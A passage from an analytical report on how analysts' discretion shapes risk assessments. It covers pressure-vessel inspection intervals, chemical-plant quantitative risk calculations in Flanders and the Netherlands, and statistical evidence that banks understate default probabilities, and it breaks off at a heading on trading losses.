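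Later inspections may not correct the mistake. An inspector who expects only thinning will measure wall thickness, which can miss cracks. The next analyst finds no record of cracking and may take this as confirmation. A wrong corrosion rate is easier to discover, because each new thickness reading tests it. Leaving a scenario out of an AI risk assessment can cause the same problem, since nobody will design a test for that scenario.

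Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same data. For example, a history of inspections that found no cracks can suggest either that the vessel has none or that the inspection method could not have found them. HSE tells inspectors to check that an RBI team has considered the scope and technique of past inspections, and it criticises schemes that set intervals from previous inspection reports alone.

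Some of the differences came from assumptions hidden in the participants' software. Programs can differ in their default values for missing data or their rules for turning a description into a score, and users may not know about them. HSE notes that companies that develop their own method typically understand its inputs better than those that buy one. It says outside software can still work well if staff understand the built-in assumptions well enough to recognise the limits of the result. Locking the software version would ensure that two analysts with the same inputs got the same answer, but an unsuitable default would then affect both.

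The trial also found that averaging can understate a serious danger to people. Suppose a method scores consequences from 1 to 5, and a failure scores 5 for safety, 1 for lost production and 1 for environmental damage. The average is 2.3, which would put a potentially fatal release in the lower half of the scale. Using the highest of the three scores would keep it at 5. HSE's guidance warns about averaging financial and safety consequences, and a convention could fix how the scores are combined for every vessel.

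### What the spread measures

Nobody in the trial stood to gain from a longer inspection interval, so the differences between results measure analyst freedom, the set of defensible choices open to the person doing the assessment. The trial provides no evidence that anyone used that freedom to reach a desired result. Honest disagreement, mistakes and the use of different methods could explain all of the variation. An operator with a stake in the result could still exploit that variation through expert shopping.

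The trial had only seven participants, too few to establish how large the differences usually are. They also used different methods, so it is hard to tell how much a common method would have reduced the spread. API 581 can bring damage factors closer together once analysts have agreed on the mechanisms and corrosion rates, but the participants had already disagreed on the mechanisms. A team assessing its own plant can also question the operators and look at the equipment, which might reduce the disagreement. Benchmarks of risk calculations for accidents across an entire site have also found large differences.

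### Evidence that operators adjust the inputs

To prove tuning, an investigator would need to show that an operator changed an input because of the inspection date it produced. Guidance from HSE, the regulator, comes closest to such evidence. British law requires pressure systems to have a written scheme of examination that states how and how often inspectors must examine them. HSE says it upholds one of its rules on postponement to stop "less diligent operators" from repeatedly reviewing these schemes before "inconvenient" examinations. HSE therefore takes the possibility seriously enough to guard against it, but gives no cases or numbers.

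Accident investigations provide stronger evidence that wrong inputs are dangerous. In April 2010 a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven workers. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that hot hydrogen had damaged the steel from within. The company's damage reviews had relied on the exchanger's design conditions instead of its actual operating conditions. The board also found that the steel had failed under conditions that were safe according to the standard curve the industry used to decide when carbon steel was at risk.

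The curve was a convention set in advance, but it was wrong, and an analyst who followed it exactly would have underestimated the danger at every refinery with similar equipment.

At the Chevron refinery in Richmond, California, a corroded pipe ruptured in August 2012 and caused a large fire. The section that failed contained little silicon, which made it corrode faster than neighbouring sections. Chevron had measured the thickness of other parts of the line, so its readings understated the corrosion in the part that failed. Chevron's own specialists had recommended inspecting every component in pipes of this kind, but the refinery had not done so on this line. Deciding against a costly inspection is close to what we would expect from a company with a motive to tune its risk assessments, but it doesn't show that anyone altered a risk calculation to avoid the work.

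In 2001 a pipe elbow failed near a water injection point at the ConocoPhillips Humber refinery in Britain, causing an explosion and fire. *Public Report of the Fire and Explosion at the ConocoPhillips Humber Refinery* examines how the company managed corrosion, pipework inspection and risk-based inspection (RBI). The company later adopted an RBI process that draws on inspectors, corrosion engineers and operating staff, and uses inspection results to re-evaluate the original conclusions.

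Together, these cases are stronger evidence for checking inputs against the condition of the plant than for any claim about how often operators tune them. An assessment that uses too low a corrosion rate will overestimate the remaining wall thickness, whether the analyst wanted a later inspection date or made a mistake.

### Written rules, team review and audits

The industry has developed several ways to limit these problems. The *Industry Survey of Risk Based Life Management Practices* (2002) found no established, uniform guidance across the sectors it covered, and signs that companies lacked the resources and training to apply risk-based methods. HSE commissioned a report on good practice from TWI, a British engineering research organisation, and the insurer Royal & SunAlliance. According to TWI's *HSE Best Practice for Risk Based Inspection*, the report covers data, team skills, inspection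 plans and the reliability of inspection techniques, and includes an audit tool. HSE normally expects operators to follow these practices or show that their own are equally effective.

The rules address several of the choices on which participants in the round robin differed. Teams should include people from different disciplines, identify damage mechanisms systematically, and justify leaving any equipment out of the programme. Where they know little about an item, they should raise its estimated likelihood of failure, which prevents an operator from getting a longer inspection interval by failing to collect data.

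HSE normally considers three people the minimum for a risk-based inspection team. The team should record how it reached its qualitative judgements, so that a later reviewer can more easily see which ones changed the inspection date. The leader should be independent of "the direct pressures of the production function" and senior enough to resist them, but still works for the operator.

HSE also gives its inspectors questions to ask about why the company adopted RBI, who is on the team, whether the company has validated its data, and whether it checks its assumptions about damage mechanisms, including those it has ruled out. HSE regards the lack of any such check as a cause for concern at high-consequence plants, and wants inspection plans to include sample checks for unexpected damage. These sample checks can reveal that a mechanism was wrongly ruled out early in the assessment, and they require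 no evidence of the analyst's motives.

If an inspection leads the team to reassess the risk, HSE expects the team to document the changes. This record resembles a deviation log, although a full log would also include each change's effect on the inspection date. In the invented vessel's log, the entry "corrosion rate revised from 0.2 to 0.1875 mm a year" would seem trivial without the words "inspection postponed by four years".

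### Limits that do not depend on the calculation

An operator can follow a good procedure and still set an inspection date that is too late, so inspection codes also include fixed limits. API 510, an inspection code for pressure vessels, by default limits the time between internal examinations to ten years or half the vessel's remaining life, whichever is shorter. Remaining life is the time before the wall becomes too thin to use safely.

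If the invented vessel needs a wall of at least 16 mm, it has 4 mm to spare. At a corrosion rate of 0.2 mm a year, it has 20 years left, so the half-life rule sets a limit of ten years, five fewer than the risk calculation allows. If the analyst assumes 0.1 mm a year, the remaining life doubles to 40 years and the half-life limit rises to 20, because the rule uses the same corrosion rate as the risk calculation. The ten-year maximum does not depend on that rate, so it would still require an inspection in year 10.

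API 510 weakens this protection by allowing an RBI assessment to justify a longer interval. A company that uses this exemption can override the half-life rule and the ten-year maximum with a favourable calculation. These limits are binding only if the company or its regulator withdraws the exemption.

HSE leaves less of the decision to the operator's calculation. A change to the written scheme needs the agreement of a "competent person", the legal term for the expert who certifies it. The scheme should also be more cautious where the data are uncertain or a failure would be severe. New equipment usually gets a shorter first inspection interval, because its owner has no operating experience to support a low estimate. HSE expects convincing cases for never examining an item to be very rare, and tells inspectors to refer any such argument to a specialist.

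The strongest of these limits applies to the examination already due. If a reassessment shows a high safety risk and calls for a shorter interval, the operator should shorten the interval as soon as reasonably practicable. If the reassessment supports a longer interval, the operator must still carry out the next examination by the existing date. It can postpone that examination only through a formal procedure that includes notifying HSE.

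Suppose the invented vessel has an examination due in year 10, and in year 9 the operator reduces its assumed corrosion rate to 0.1 mm a year. The calculation now gives an interval of 30 years, but the examination still goes ahead. Inspectors measure the wall at 18 mm, 4 mm less than at the first reading 20 years earlier. Even if both readings are wrong by up to half a millimetre, the average rate is between 0.15 and 0.25 mm a year, so the operator can no longer defend 0.1.

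## Before and after: chemical-plant risk calculations under prescribed methods

Analysts who calculate the risk of whole chemical plants have compared results before and after adopting a common method, which the inspection round robin did not do. The governments of Flanders (the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium) and the Netherlands both found that a plant's calculated risk depended heavily on who did the calculation. Flanders responded with a manual of conventions, and the Netherlands with a manual and a compulsory computer program.

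### How a calculation decides a permit

A quantitative risk assessment (QRA) of a chemical plant starts with a list of ways a dangerous substance could escape, such as a burst tank or a broken pipe. The analyst gives each one a failure frequency, then calculates how far the gas, fire or blast would reach in different weather and what share of the people there would die. Adding up all the accidents gives the individual risk at each point, which is the probability that a person who stayed there all year, outdoors and unprotected, would die in an accident. A line through points of equal risk is a risk contour. Analysts also calculate societal risk, which is how often an accident would kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people.

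*Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) explains that Dutch law prohibits houses and schools inside the contour where individual risk is one in a million a year. *New Manual for Risk Calculations in Flanders* (Imbrechts, 2019) explains that a Flemish plant must meet criteria for three contours (one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million) and a limit on societal risk to get an environmental permit. To do the calculation, the company hires an expert from the government's list of recognised experts.

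### Benchmarks of the same plant

In an early European round robin, which the industry calls a benchmark, teams assessed an ammonia store. The aims, listed in the European Commission's research database, CORDIS, included comparing methods and data and finding out how large the uncertainties were and where they came from. Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published the results in 1992. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) cites that benchmark and two later ones as evidence that the results of risk calculations depend strongly on expert judgement.

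In *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) compared five combinations of method and software on an invented plant at a randomly chosen place in the Netherlands. They asked the participants to follow the "coloured books", which are official but non-binding guidelines. Every participant departed from them somewhere. Some had software that could not follow the books, some found a rule too hard to apply, and some preferred another method on principle. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2002), which published the benchmark, did not expect permit authorities to notice such departures in practice.

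Most of the results still fell within a factor of ten of one another, which RIVM considered a great improvement on earlier benchmarks. Participants differed little on accidents the books covered, and more where the method was less well established. RIVM thought further improvement would be difficult unless the law made the books compulsory.

ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001, looked more closely at the causes. Seven teams from six countries assessed another ammonia store, with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. They had the same documents, a site visit and answers to their questions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that, among the five teams with comparable results, the average radius of the one-in-a-million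 contour ranged from 820 to 1,676 m, and that of the one-in-100,000 contour from 125 to 1,310 m. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, although the organisers had invented a dense population near the plant to expose such differences.

Six teams also calculated how often particular accidents would happen. Lauridsen and colleagues then gave them common values for some inputs, such as pipe lengths, hours of use and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest.

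| Accident | Teams' own inputs | Some common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The common inputs nearly eliminated the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 m, and one had assumed the pipe was in use only 20 hours a year. But an assessor at a real plant could look these facts up, so part of the original disagreement came from the exercise itself.

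The teams had disagreed about tanks and unloading arms mainly over which causes of failure to include and which published data to use. The common inputs did not specify either. One team split the failure of the truck's unloading arm into four causes, found data for only one and guessed the other three. Without that team's estimate, the ratio would have been 40 instead of 14,000. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

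The teams also used the same words for different events. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. For a burst pressurised tank, the teams' estimates of the distance within which the gas could kill at least 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 m.

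Lauridsen and colleagues call much of this variation "operational", meaning that it came from analysts' judgements, national habits and access to data more than from gaps in scientific knowledge. They also cite an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much smaller than the differences between teams. A reader of a single assessment may therefore greatly underestimate how far another analyst's result could differ. Still, the teams that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, so their assessments were more useful for deciding what to fix first than for checking a plant against a limit.

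### A second expert and a permit in Flanders

Unlike the benchmark teams, Flemish companies stood to gain from a low estimate. Imbrechts, who works for the Flemish government, reports that a few plants had exceeded the risk criteria and could not get a permit. The companies had another expert redo the calculations. This expert calculated a much lower risk, and the plants could then get the permit.

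This is closer to expert shopping than anything in the inspection trial, because the companies had a stake in the result and the second calculation changed the decision. But Imbrechts gives no names or figures and does not say why the companies switched experts. The first expert may have been too cautious. We would also expect the submitted second results to be lower even if second experts were as likely to find more risk as less, because a company has no reason to submit a calculation that makes its position worse.

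### Four experts before and after agreeing conventions

The Flemish government then had four experts, each with different software, calculate the risk of the same invented installations. They first discussed each case so that they all started with the same data, and then calculated the risk in their usual way. After comparing results, they agreed on conventions for the models and parameters, then calculated the risk again. The table gives the greatest distance, in metres, from the edge of the installation to the one-in-a-million contour.

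| Case | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire, before | 532 | 333 | 275 | 88 | 6.0 |
| Warehouse fire, after | 200 | 252 | 333 | 270 | 1.7 |
| Pentane tank, before | 416 | 87 | 56 | 95 | 7.4 |
| Pentane tank, after | 165 | 89 | 56 | 195 | 3.5 |
| Butadiene tank, before | 140 | 55 | 81 | 30 | 4.7 |
| Butadiene tank, after | 45 | 36 | 55 | 32 | 1.7 |

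Before the experts agreed on conventions, the choice of expert could decide whether a plant got its permit. In Expert 1's calculations, both the warehouse and the pentane tank exceeded the limit on societal risk, while Expert 4 found no societal risk for the warehouse. The most lenient expert varied by installation, with Expert 4 calculating the shortest distance for the warehouse and the butadiene tank, and Expert 3 for the pentane tank. After the experts agreed on conventions for the warehouse, Expert 1's distance went from the longest to the shortest.

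The warehouse result looks better than it is because the experts never settled the most important choice, which was whether to include plume rise. Hot smoke rises and may carry toxic gas over the heads of people nearby. Only Expert 4 included this effect in the first calculation. The experts agreed to do the second calculation both ways, and the table's "after" figures exclude plume rise. When it was included, the distances were much shorter and the societal risk disappeared. An analyst who could still choose between the two versions would influence the permit more than all the agreed conventions combined.

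In the pentane case, the conventions covered the release, the spreading and evaporation of the pool, and the resulting fires and explosions. With the conventions applied, Expert 1's distance fell from 416 to 165 m, and Expert 4's rose from 95 to 195 m. The other three experts' distances had been within a factor of 1.7 of one another, but afterwards they differed by a factor of 3.5. Imbrechts notes that some programs could not apply every convention, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

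The experts assessed the butadiene tank later, using the pentane conventions from the start. Their results still differed by a factor of 4.7 until they agreed further rules, mainly on how much of the escaping liquid turns to vapour or spray. The range for the more distant one-in-ten-million contour narrowed only slightly, from 615–825 m to 645–805 m.

Imbrechts also reports that earlier conventions carried over to similar cases. The experts applied the pentane rules to a tank of liquefied natural gas, and the butadiene rules to a tank of chlorine and an underground tank. Their first results differed less in these cases, and adding more rules changed little. This is useful evidence, because a convention has to work on cases that its writers have not yet calculated.

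Four experts are too few to show how much conventions would usually help. They also saw one another's results before recalculating, so they may have converged partly because nobody wanted to be far from the rest. The trial measured only agreement. The plants were invented, so nobody could use a real accident to check whether the new distances were more accurate than the old ones.

Flanders published its manual in April 2017 and made it compulsory from August for new safety reports supporting a permit. The manual covers each main stage of the calculation, from failure frequencies to the effects on people, but experts may still choose their software. Imbrechts called it only a first step, partly because the experts wanted to keep some room for judgement and no manual could cover every unusual plant.

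### One manual and one program in the Netherlands

In 2006 the Dutch government went further and decided to prescribe a detailed manual and a single program, SAFETI-NL. It wrote the program into law in 2008. SAFETI-NL is a restricted version, with most parameters fixed, of a commercial program by the Norwegian risk-management company DNV. RIVM manages both the manual and the program.

Uijt de Haag and colleagues at RIVM evaluated the arrangement after five years. They concluded that calculations had become much more uniform and that companies and authorities argued less about them. Officials now receive the input files with the report and can rerun the calculation in the same program. This has revealed reports that did not match the input files, often because of copying errors. A company that quietly changed an input would run the same risk of being discovered.

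The paper gives no measurements of how much results varied before and after the method was prescribed, so the Dutch evidence for greater uniformity is weaker than the Flemish evidence, even though the Dutch rules are stricter. The Dutch evidence consists largely of users' opinions and the fact that everyone now has the same scenarios, frequencies and models. RIVM was also evaluating a method it was responsible for, though it was frank about the drawbacks.

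The program made a difficult calculation look easy. Anyone who took a four-day course could get a licence, and by 2010 about 190 organisations had one, for roughly 250 assessments a year. Flanders, by contrast, had 23 recognised experts in 12 companies. Many Dutch users had little experience, and the quality of their work varied widely. Some treated the assessment as a "blanks exercise" and accepted the default values even where the program could model the plant better, for example by including the liquid that would flow out of connected pipes after a tank failed.

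Companies also got little credit for preventing accidents, because the failure frequencies were fixed. A company that installed better equipment to keep a tank from failing usually had to use the same frequency as before, unless it could justify a lower one in detail. Users considered this a serious drawback, especially when they had proposed the equipment to solve a planning problem.

Updates were slow because each new version needed a change in the law. Before changing a model, the authorities had to find out which existing homes and plants would fall on the wrong side of a risk contour, and what that would cost. By 2013 the compulsory version was behind DNV's international version.

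### A failure frequency cut in the 1970s

The Hazardous Substances Council, which advised the Dutch government, was far more critical. Its evaluation, which van Xanten and colleagues describe, focused on filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). The accident that determines the safety distance there is a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE), in which a road tanker bursts, the liquid turns to vapour almost instantly, and the cloud can burn as a fireball.

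The Council needed an extensive investigation to find where the official probability of a BLEVE came from. It traced the figure to three studies of pressure vessels, mainly steam vessels, from 1969, 1974 and 1975. At the end of the 1970s, a Dutch study of industrial sites near Rotterdam divided the failure frequency from those studies by at least ten. The Council found no thorough argument for the reduction. Later reports repeated the lower figure, and it eventually entered the compulsory manual.

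For fixed installations, Britain's HSE used a BLEVE probability of one in 100,000 a year, 40 to 140 times the Dutch figure. The British based their frequencies on more recent data, and nobody could explain the Dutch reduction, although the comparison does not prove that the British figure was right.

For an LPG station that sells 1,000 cubic metres a year and receives tankers without heat insulation, the official method put the one-in-a-million contour 50 m from the filling point. The Council calculated that the distance would be 100 m if a BLEVE during unloading were 50% more likely, and 190 m if it were ten times as likely. So if the unexplained division by ten was wrong, the compulsory method could have allowed houses well inside the zone where the law was supposed to prohibit them.

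An invented example shows why the distance can jump like this. Suppose a tank leaks five times in a million years, killing everyone within 50 m, and ruptures 0.9 times in a million years, killing everyone within 300 m. Beyond 50 m only the rupture matters, and the risk is just under one in a million a year, so the one-in-a-million contour is at 50 m. Raising the frequency of rupture by a fifth takes the risk to 1.08 in a million, and the contour moves to 300 m. Dutch assessments used few scenarios (three for a storage tank), so small changes in a frequency could have this effect. Uijt de Haag and colleagues acknowledge the same problem.

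The Council called the method's consistency "artificially high". Different analysts got the same distance because they could not change the inputs, and the report no longer showed how uncertain those inputs were. RIVM likewise warns in its evaluation that users may take agreement between results as a sign of accuracy.

In at least one case, the manual kept a rule that the Council considered physically wrong. Under this rule, the chance that escaping gas ignites at once depends on how much gas escapes. For a BLEVE, it should depend on the cause, since gas from a tanker that bursts in a fire will certainly ignite. The manual justified the rule by the wish "to remain in agreement with previous QRAs as much as possible".

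Some fixed values made the risk look larger. According to the Dutch formula for deaths from heat, a large tanker's fireball would kill more than half of those exposed within a radius of 200 m. A British formula gave a radius of 130 m, and one from a standard textbook gave 70 m. The Council did not calculate how far such cautious choices offset the low failure frequencies.

The two evaluations agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Uijt de Haag and colleagues accept that much of the failure data dates from the 1960s, that its origin is not always clear, and that past choices were not always cautious. They describe a new procedure for revising frequencies that requires analysts to document their sources and reasoning. But RIVM judged the method mainly as a basis for consistent decisions, while the Council also asked whether it helped make plants safer. On this evidence, the prescribed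 Dutch method limited tuning by individual companies but also protected an old, unexplained choice from challenge. Neither evaluation gives the reason for that choice in the 1970s study, so the choice is not evidence of deliberate tuning.

### The four conditions for using another model

A company could ask to use a different model from the one in SAFETI-NL if it met four conditions:

- The difference had to matter for the planning decision.
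- The company had to show, by comparing the model with real data, that it was better for the case in question.
- The model had to have good documentation and reproducible results.
- Other users had to have access to it, so that a competitor with a similar plant could benefit too.

In five years, RIVM recorded two requests. It rejected one immediately because the company had not supplied enough information. In the other, a company proposed a different model of burning gas jets for a natural gas plant. The new model gave shorter flames and a smaller risk contour. After a long examination, RIVM found the model relevant, well documented and supported by a larger set of experiments, and was willing to accept it if other users could have it too.

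Companies made two requests in roughly 1,250 assessments, based on about 250 assessments a year. The standard model may have suited nearly every plant, or the conditions may have discouraged companies from making requests. Uijt de Haag and colleagues call the procedure cumbersome, which supports the second explanation.

The one successful case illustrates a weakness in the conditions. A company will pay for a validation study when a better model would shrink its contour, but has little reason to when a better model would enlarge it. Even if RIVM judges every request correctly, companies will mostly bring it corrections that shrink their contours, so someone without a stake in the result has to look for corrections that would enlarge them.

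### What changed in January 2025

On 1 January 2025, SAFETI-NL version 9.2 replaced version 8.3 as the compulsory program. The immediate reason was that the government's 2006 contract with DNV was about to expire. According to *Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (Geertzema, Pompe and Uijt de Haag, 2025), the new version has more recent data on the properties of substances and better models of hydrogen flames, heavy gases, carbon dioxide from buried pipelines, and slow upward releases.

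Several of these changes correct models that had understated the danger. In American field trials that released up to 20 tonnes of chlorine at a time, concentrations far from the source were higher than an earlier version of the program had predicted. Experiments with carbon dioxide pipelines showed that version 8.3 also underestimated concentrations near the ground.

Before the change, the consultancy AVIV compared version 8.3 with a near-final version of the new program for 59 companies, most of them chosen because it expected their results to change. The one-in-a-million contour grew for 19 companies, and in one case the larger contour may have taken in a vulnerable building. In its summary, RIVM calls the differences very small, which may be fair for Dutch companies in general but does not describe those 19.

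The largest increase, between 60% and 100%, was for a warehouse where toxic chemicals could escape unburned in a fire. RIVM traced it to a bug in version 8.3, which had made the contour too small by ignoring the building's effect on the surrounding air, which keeps more of the chemical near the ground. Everyone who used the compulsory version for this kind of release would have had the same error, but a single comparison was enough to expose it, and an update then fixed it for all users.

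The rules for such warehouses changed at the same time. Analysts must now model unburned chemicals as a release inside the building, as they already did for the products of the fire. RIVM expects this to shrink most of the contours again, though it may enlarge some. Changing a program and its rules together makes it harder to tell how much each affected a particular plant.

For high-pressure gas pipelines, the update also reuses unchanged the failure frequencies of an older program, CAROLA. The developers validated these frequencies, but outsiders cannot check them because the data and the exact models are not public. Geertzema and colleagues state that the frequencies therefore no longer meet RIVM's own criteria. RIVM wants the developers to publish the models and the validation, and otherwise intends to derive new frequencies from public data. The update does not settle the Council's complaint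 about pressure vessels either, because the listed changes are to the models of release, fire and dispersion.

### Why Flanders did not freeze one program

A written manual leaves some choices to the people who write the software. *Quantifying Safety with a QRA* (Boot, 2013) compared several programs that were all said to follow the same Dutch guideline. Even with identical accident frequencies and areas of harm, the calculated individual risk could differ by about 50%, especially close to the source. Some programs replaced the real shape of a toxic cloud with a few simple blocks and used a single chance of death throughout each block.

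Boot works for TNO, the Dutch research organisation that makes a rival to SAFETI-NL, and so had an interest in opposing a compulsory program. He proposes prescribing the method in much more detail, with default values that analysts may change if they give reasons and report the values they used. This would produce a kind of deviation log, but someone would still have to judge the reasons.

*Road to more uniform and more transparent results for the QRA* (Imbrechts and Gommers, 2025) summarises a review in which Flanders considered the question again. Years after the manual became compulsory, the government still found the results not uniform enough. The review compared twelve options, from more knowledge-sharing between experts to having a single organisation do every calculation. Government staff scored each option for uniformity and transparency, feasibility, and other advantages and disadvantages.

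A compulsory program would have removed only one cause of the differences. Two experts using the same program can still interpret the same plant differently, and every update makes new results differ from old ones. Imbrechts and Gommers conclude that complete uniformity would require a compulsory program that nobody could change. The government rejected such a fixed program because it wanted to include new scientific knowledge.

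Giving all the work to one organisation scored highest for uniformity and would have ended expert shopping, since companies would have had nobody else to ask. But the government would have become dependent on one supplier, experts elsewhere would have learned less, and companies would have lost their choice of expert. None of the groups consulted preferred this option. The reviewers also decided against making companies alternate between experts from one permit application to the next, again because companies would lose their freedom of choice, although some had used that freedom to replace a high estimate with a low one.

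The government chose to pay for more joint studies of difficult cases and to recalculate assessments itself with a reference program. It may later use ADAM, a program from the European Commission's research centre, but ADAM calculates only the effects of accidents and would need further development to produce a full risk assessment. The review also advises experts to record which software version they used.

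With recalculation, a company can still choose its expert and the expert can still use judgement, but a low result has to hold up against the government's own figure, which the company did not pay for. The government will need more staff and money to recalculate results. It intends to use its figure to discuss assumptions with the expert, but Imbrechts and Gommers give no rule for which figure decides the permit if the two still differ.

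## Statistical studies of banks that model their own risk

Loans go bad much more often than chemical plants have accidents, so banks' risk estimates can be checked against what later happened, while most estimates for chemical plants cannot. A large bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default in the coming year, and a year later its regulator can count the defaults. In many countries, the bank also has a motive to estimate low, because a lower estimate can reduce the capital it must hold. Economists can therefore look for statistical evidence of tuning across tens of thousands of loans.

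### How a bank's estimates determine its capital

A bank's capital, which is mainly money from its shareholders and profits it has kept, absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Shareholders usually prefer the bank to hold less capital, because the same profit on less capital is a higher return.

International rules on bank capital come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. Its first agreement, in 1988, gave each broad type of asset a fixed risk weight and required capital of 8% of the weighted total. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan needed €800,000 of capital however safe the borrower was. The second agreement, from 2004, allowed banks with approved models to supply their own estimates of three quantities:

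- Probability of default: the chance that the borrower will default within a year.
- Loss given default: the share of the debt that the bank will lose if that happens.
- Exposure at default: how much the borrower will owe at that point.

A formula set by the Basel Committee converts a bank's estimates of the probability of default and the loss given default into a risk weight for each loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives an example with a loss given default of 35%. If the bank lowers its estimate of the probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8%, the risk weight falls from 90% to 75%. On a €10 million loan, the required capital falls from €720,000 to €600,000, although nothing about the borrower has changed. Because the risk weight is proportional to the loss given default, the bank could get the same reduction by lowering that estimate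 from 35% to about 29%.

Researchers need many loans to judge which probability was right, because whether this one borrower defaults is almost no evidence either way. A bank with 1,000 such loans would expect 15 defaults a year at the higher probability and 8 at the lower one. If the lower probability were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the chance of 15 or more defaults in a year would be less than 2%. But many borrowers default together in a recession, so researchers also need several years of data, or a comparison between loans that went through the same recession.

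A low risk estimate can come from better information as well as from tuning. A bank that has lent to a company for decades may know that the company is safer than its accounts suggest. To tell the two causes apart, researchers check whether estimates are lower where a low estimate saves the bank more, and whether the estimates are consistent with defaults and interest rates.

### German loans under two sets of rules

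Germany's largest banks moved to the new rules one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. During that time they estimated the probability of default for all their loans, but the estimate affected the capital requirement only in portfolios that had already moved. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) compared loans in portfolios that had moved with loans in those that had not, at 45 banks from 2008 to 2012, using central bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million.

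| | Bank's estimate affects capital | Bank's estimate does not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49% | 62% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

In the group where the estimates affected capital, they were lower than the actual default rate in all five years. In the other group, they matched the actual rate in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards.

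The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, so their estimates should have been similar. The estimates were still lower where they affected capital. Across all the comparisons, including those that did not hold the company constant, the gap was between 22% and 45%.

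The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which better information would not explain. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. But a bank may also charge more where it faces little competition. The researchers also had to infer interest rates from companies' accounts and repayment patterns, which they could do for only a small share of the loans.

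To address the question of competition, they used the fact that the Basel formula is more sensitive to changes in low default probabilities. Lowering the probability of default by half a percentage point cuts the risk weight by about 30 points for a borrower that starts at 1%, but by only 8 points for one that starts at 3%. A bank tuning its estimates would therefore gain most by understating the risk of its safer borrowers. For companies with below-average estimates, banks understated defaults by about one percentage point more where the estimates affected capital, while the difference for riskier companies was not statistically significant.

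The banks and their supervisors chose which portfolios to move first, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment. They generally started with the portfolios on which the bank had the most data, which should have made those estimates more accurate. Supervisors also approved a model only after the bank had used it for at least three years and shown that it did not over- or underpredict defaults. That check evidently did not keep the estimates accurate once they affected capital. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), the published version of the study, reports that under-reporting was greater at banks that gained more from it.

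### Several banks rating the same loan

Large American loans often come from a group of banks called a syndicate, and the biggest banks in it each report their own estimates of the loan's risk to regulators. Plosser and Santos compared the estimates of 15 banks on nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate of the probability of default was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

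Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, so those differences may not all be honest disagreement. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio was, its estimate of the probability of default was 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point.

Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates. The arithmetic alone would produce the opposite pattern, because a low estimate reduces a bank's risk-weighted assets and so raises its capital ratio. Plosser and Santos also found that a bank's estimates fell relative to other banks' when its own capital ratio fell. This counts against the explanation that banks with little capital are simply less cautious by nature, since their estimates should then stay low all the time.

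Another possibility is that banks with little capital join only the loans they consider unusually safe. Plosser and Santos tested this on new loans where the bank had arranged the syndicate and so was less free to stay out, and the link with capital was even stronger. These banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they set, whereas they should have explained more if the banks had better information.

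The study measures bias relative to other banks, without checking the estimates against defaults, so the median could be wrong. Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet affect capital, though they already had a reason to build favourable models. An earlier paper, *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013), found that nine large American banks differed widely on the same loans, but that only a few set their probabilities of default systematically high or low, which suggests caution about how common the bias is. Some disagreement also seems to reflect real uncertainty about the borrower. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, found that borrowers paid more for loans on which banks disagreed because of their models, incentives or private information, even after allowing for other measures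 of risk.

The American and German results conflict on which loans show more bias. Plosser and Santos found more on risky loans, while Behn and colleagues found more on safe ones, and both explain their result with the same Basel formula. Behn and colleagues argue that banks will lower their risk estimates where a small cut saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos argue that a risky loan needs a larger cut to save the same amount. If the formula can explain either pattern, finding one of them is not strong evidence of tuning. This weakens the German study's answer on competition between banks, but not its comparison of the estimates with actual defaults.

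### Trading losses and value at risk

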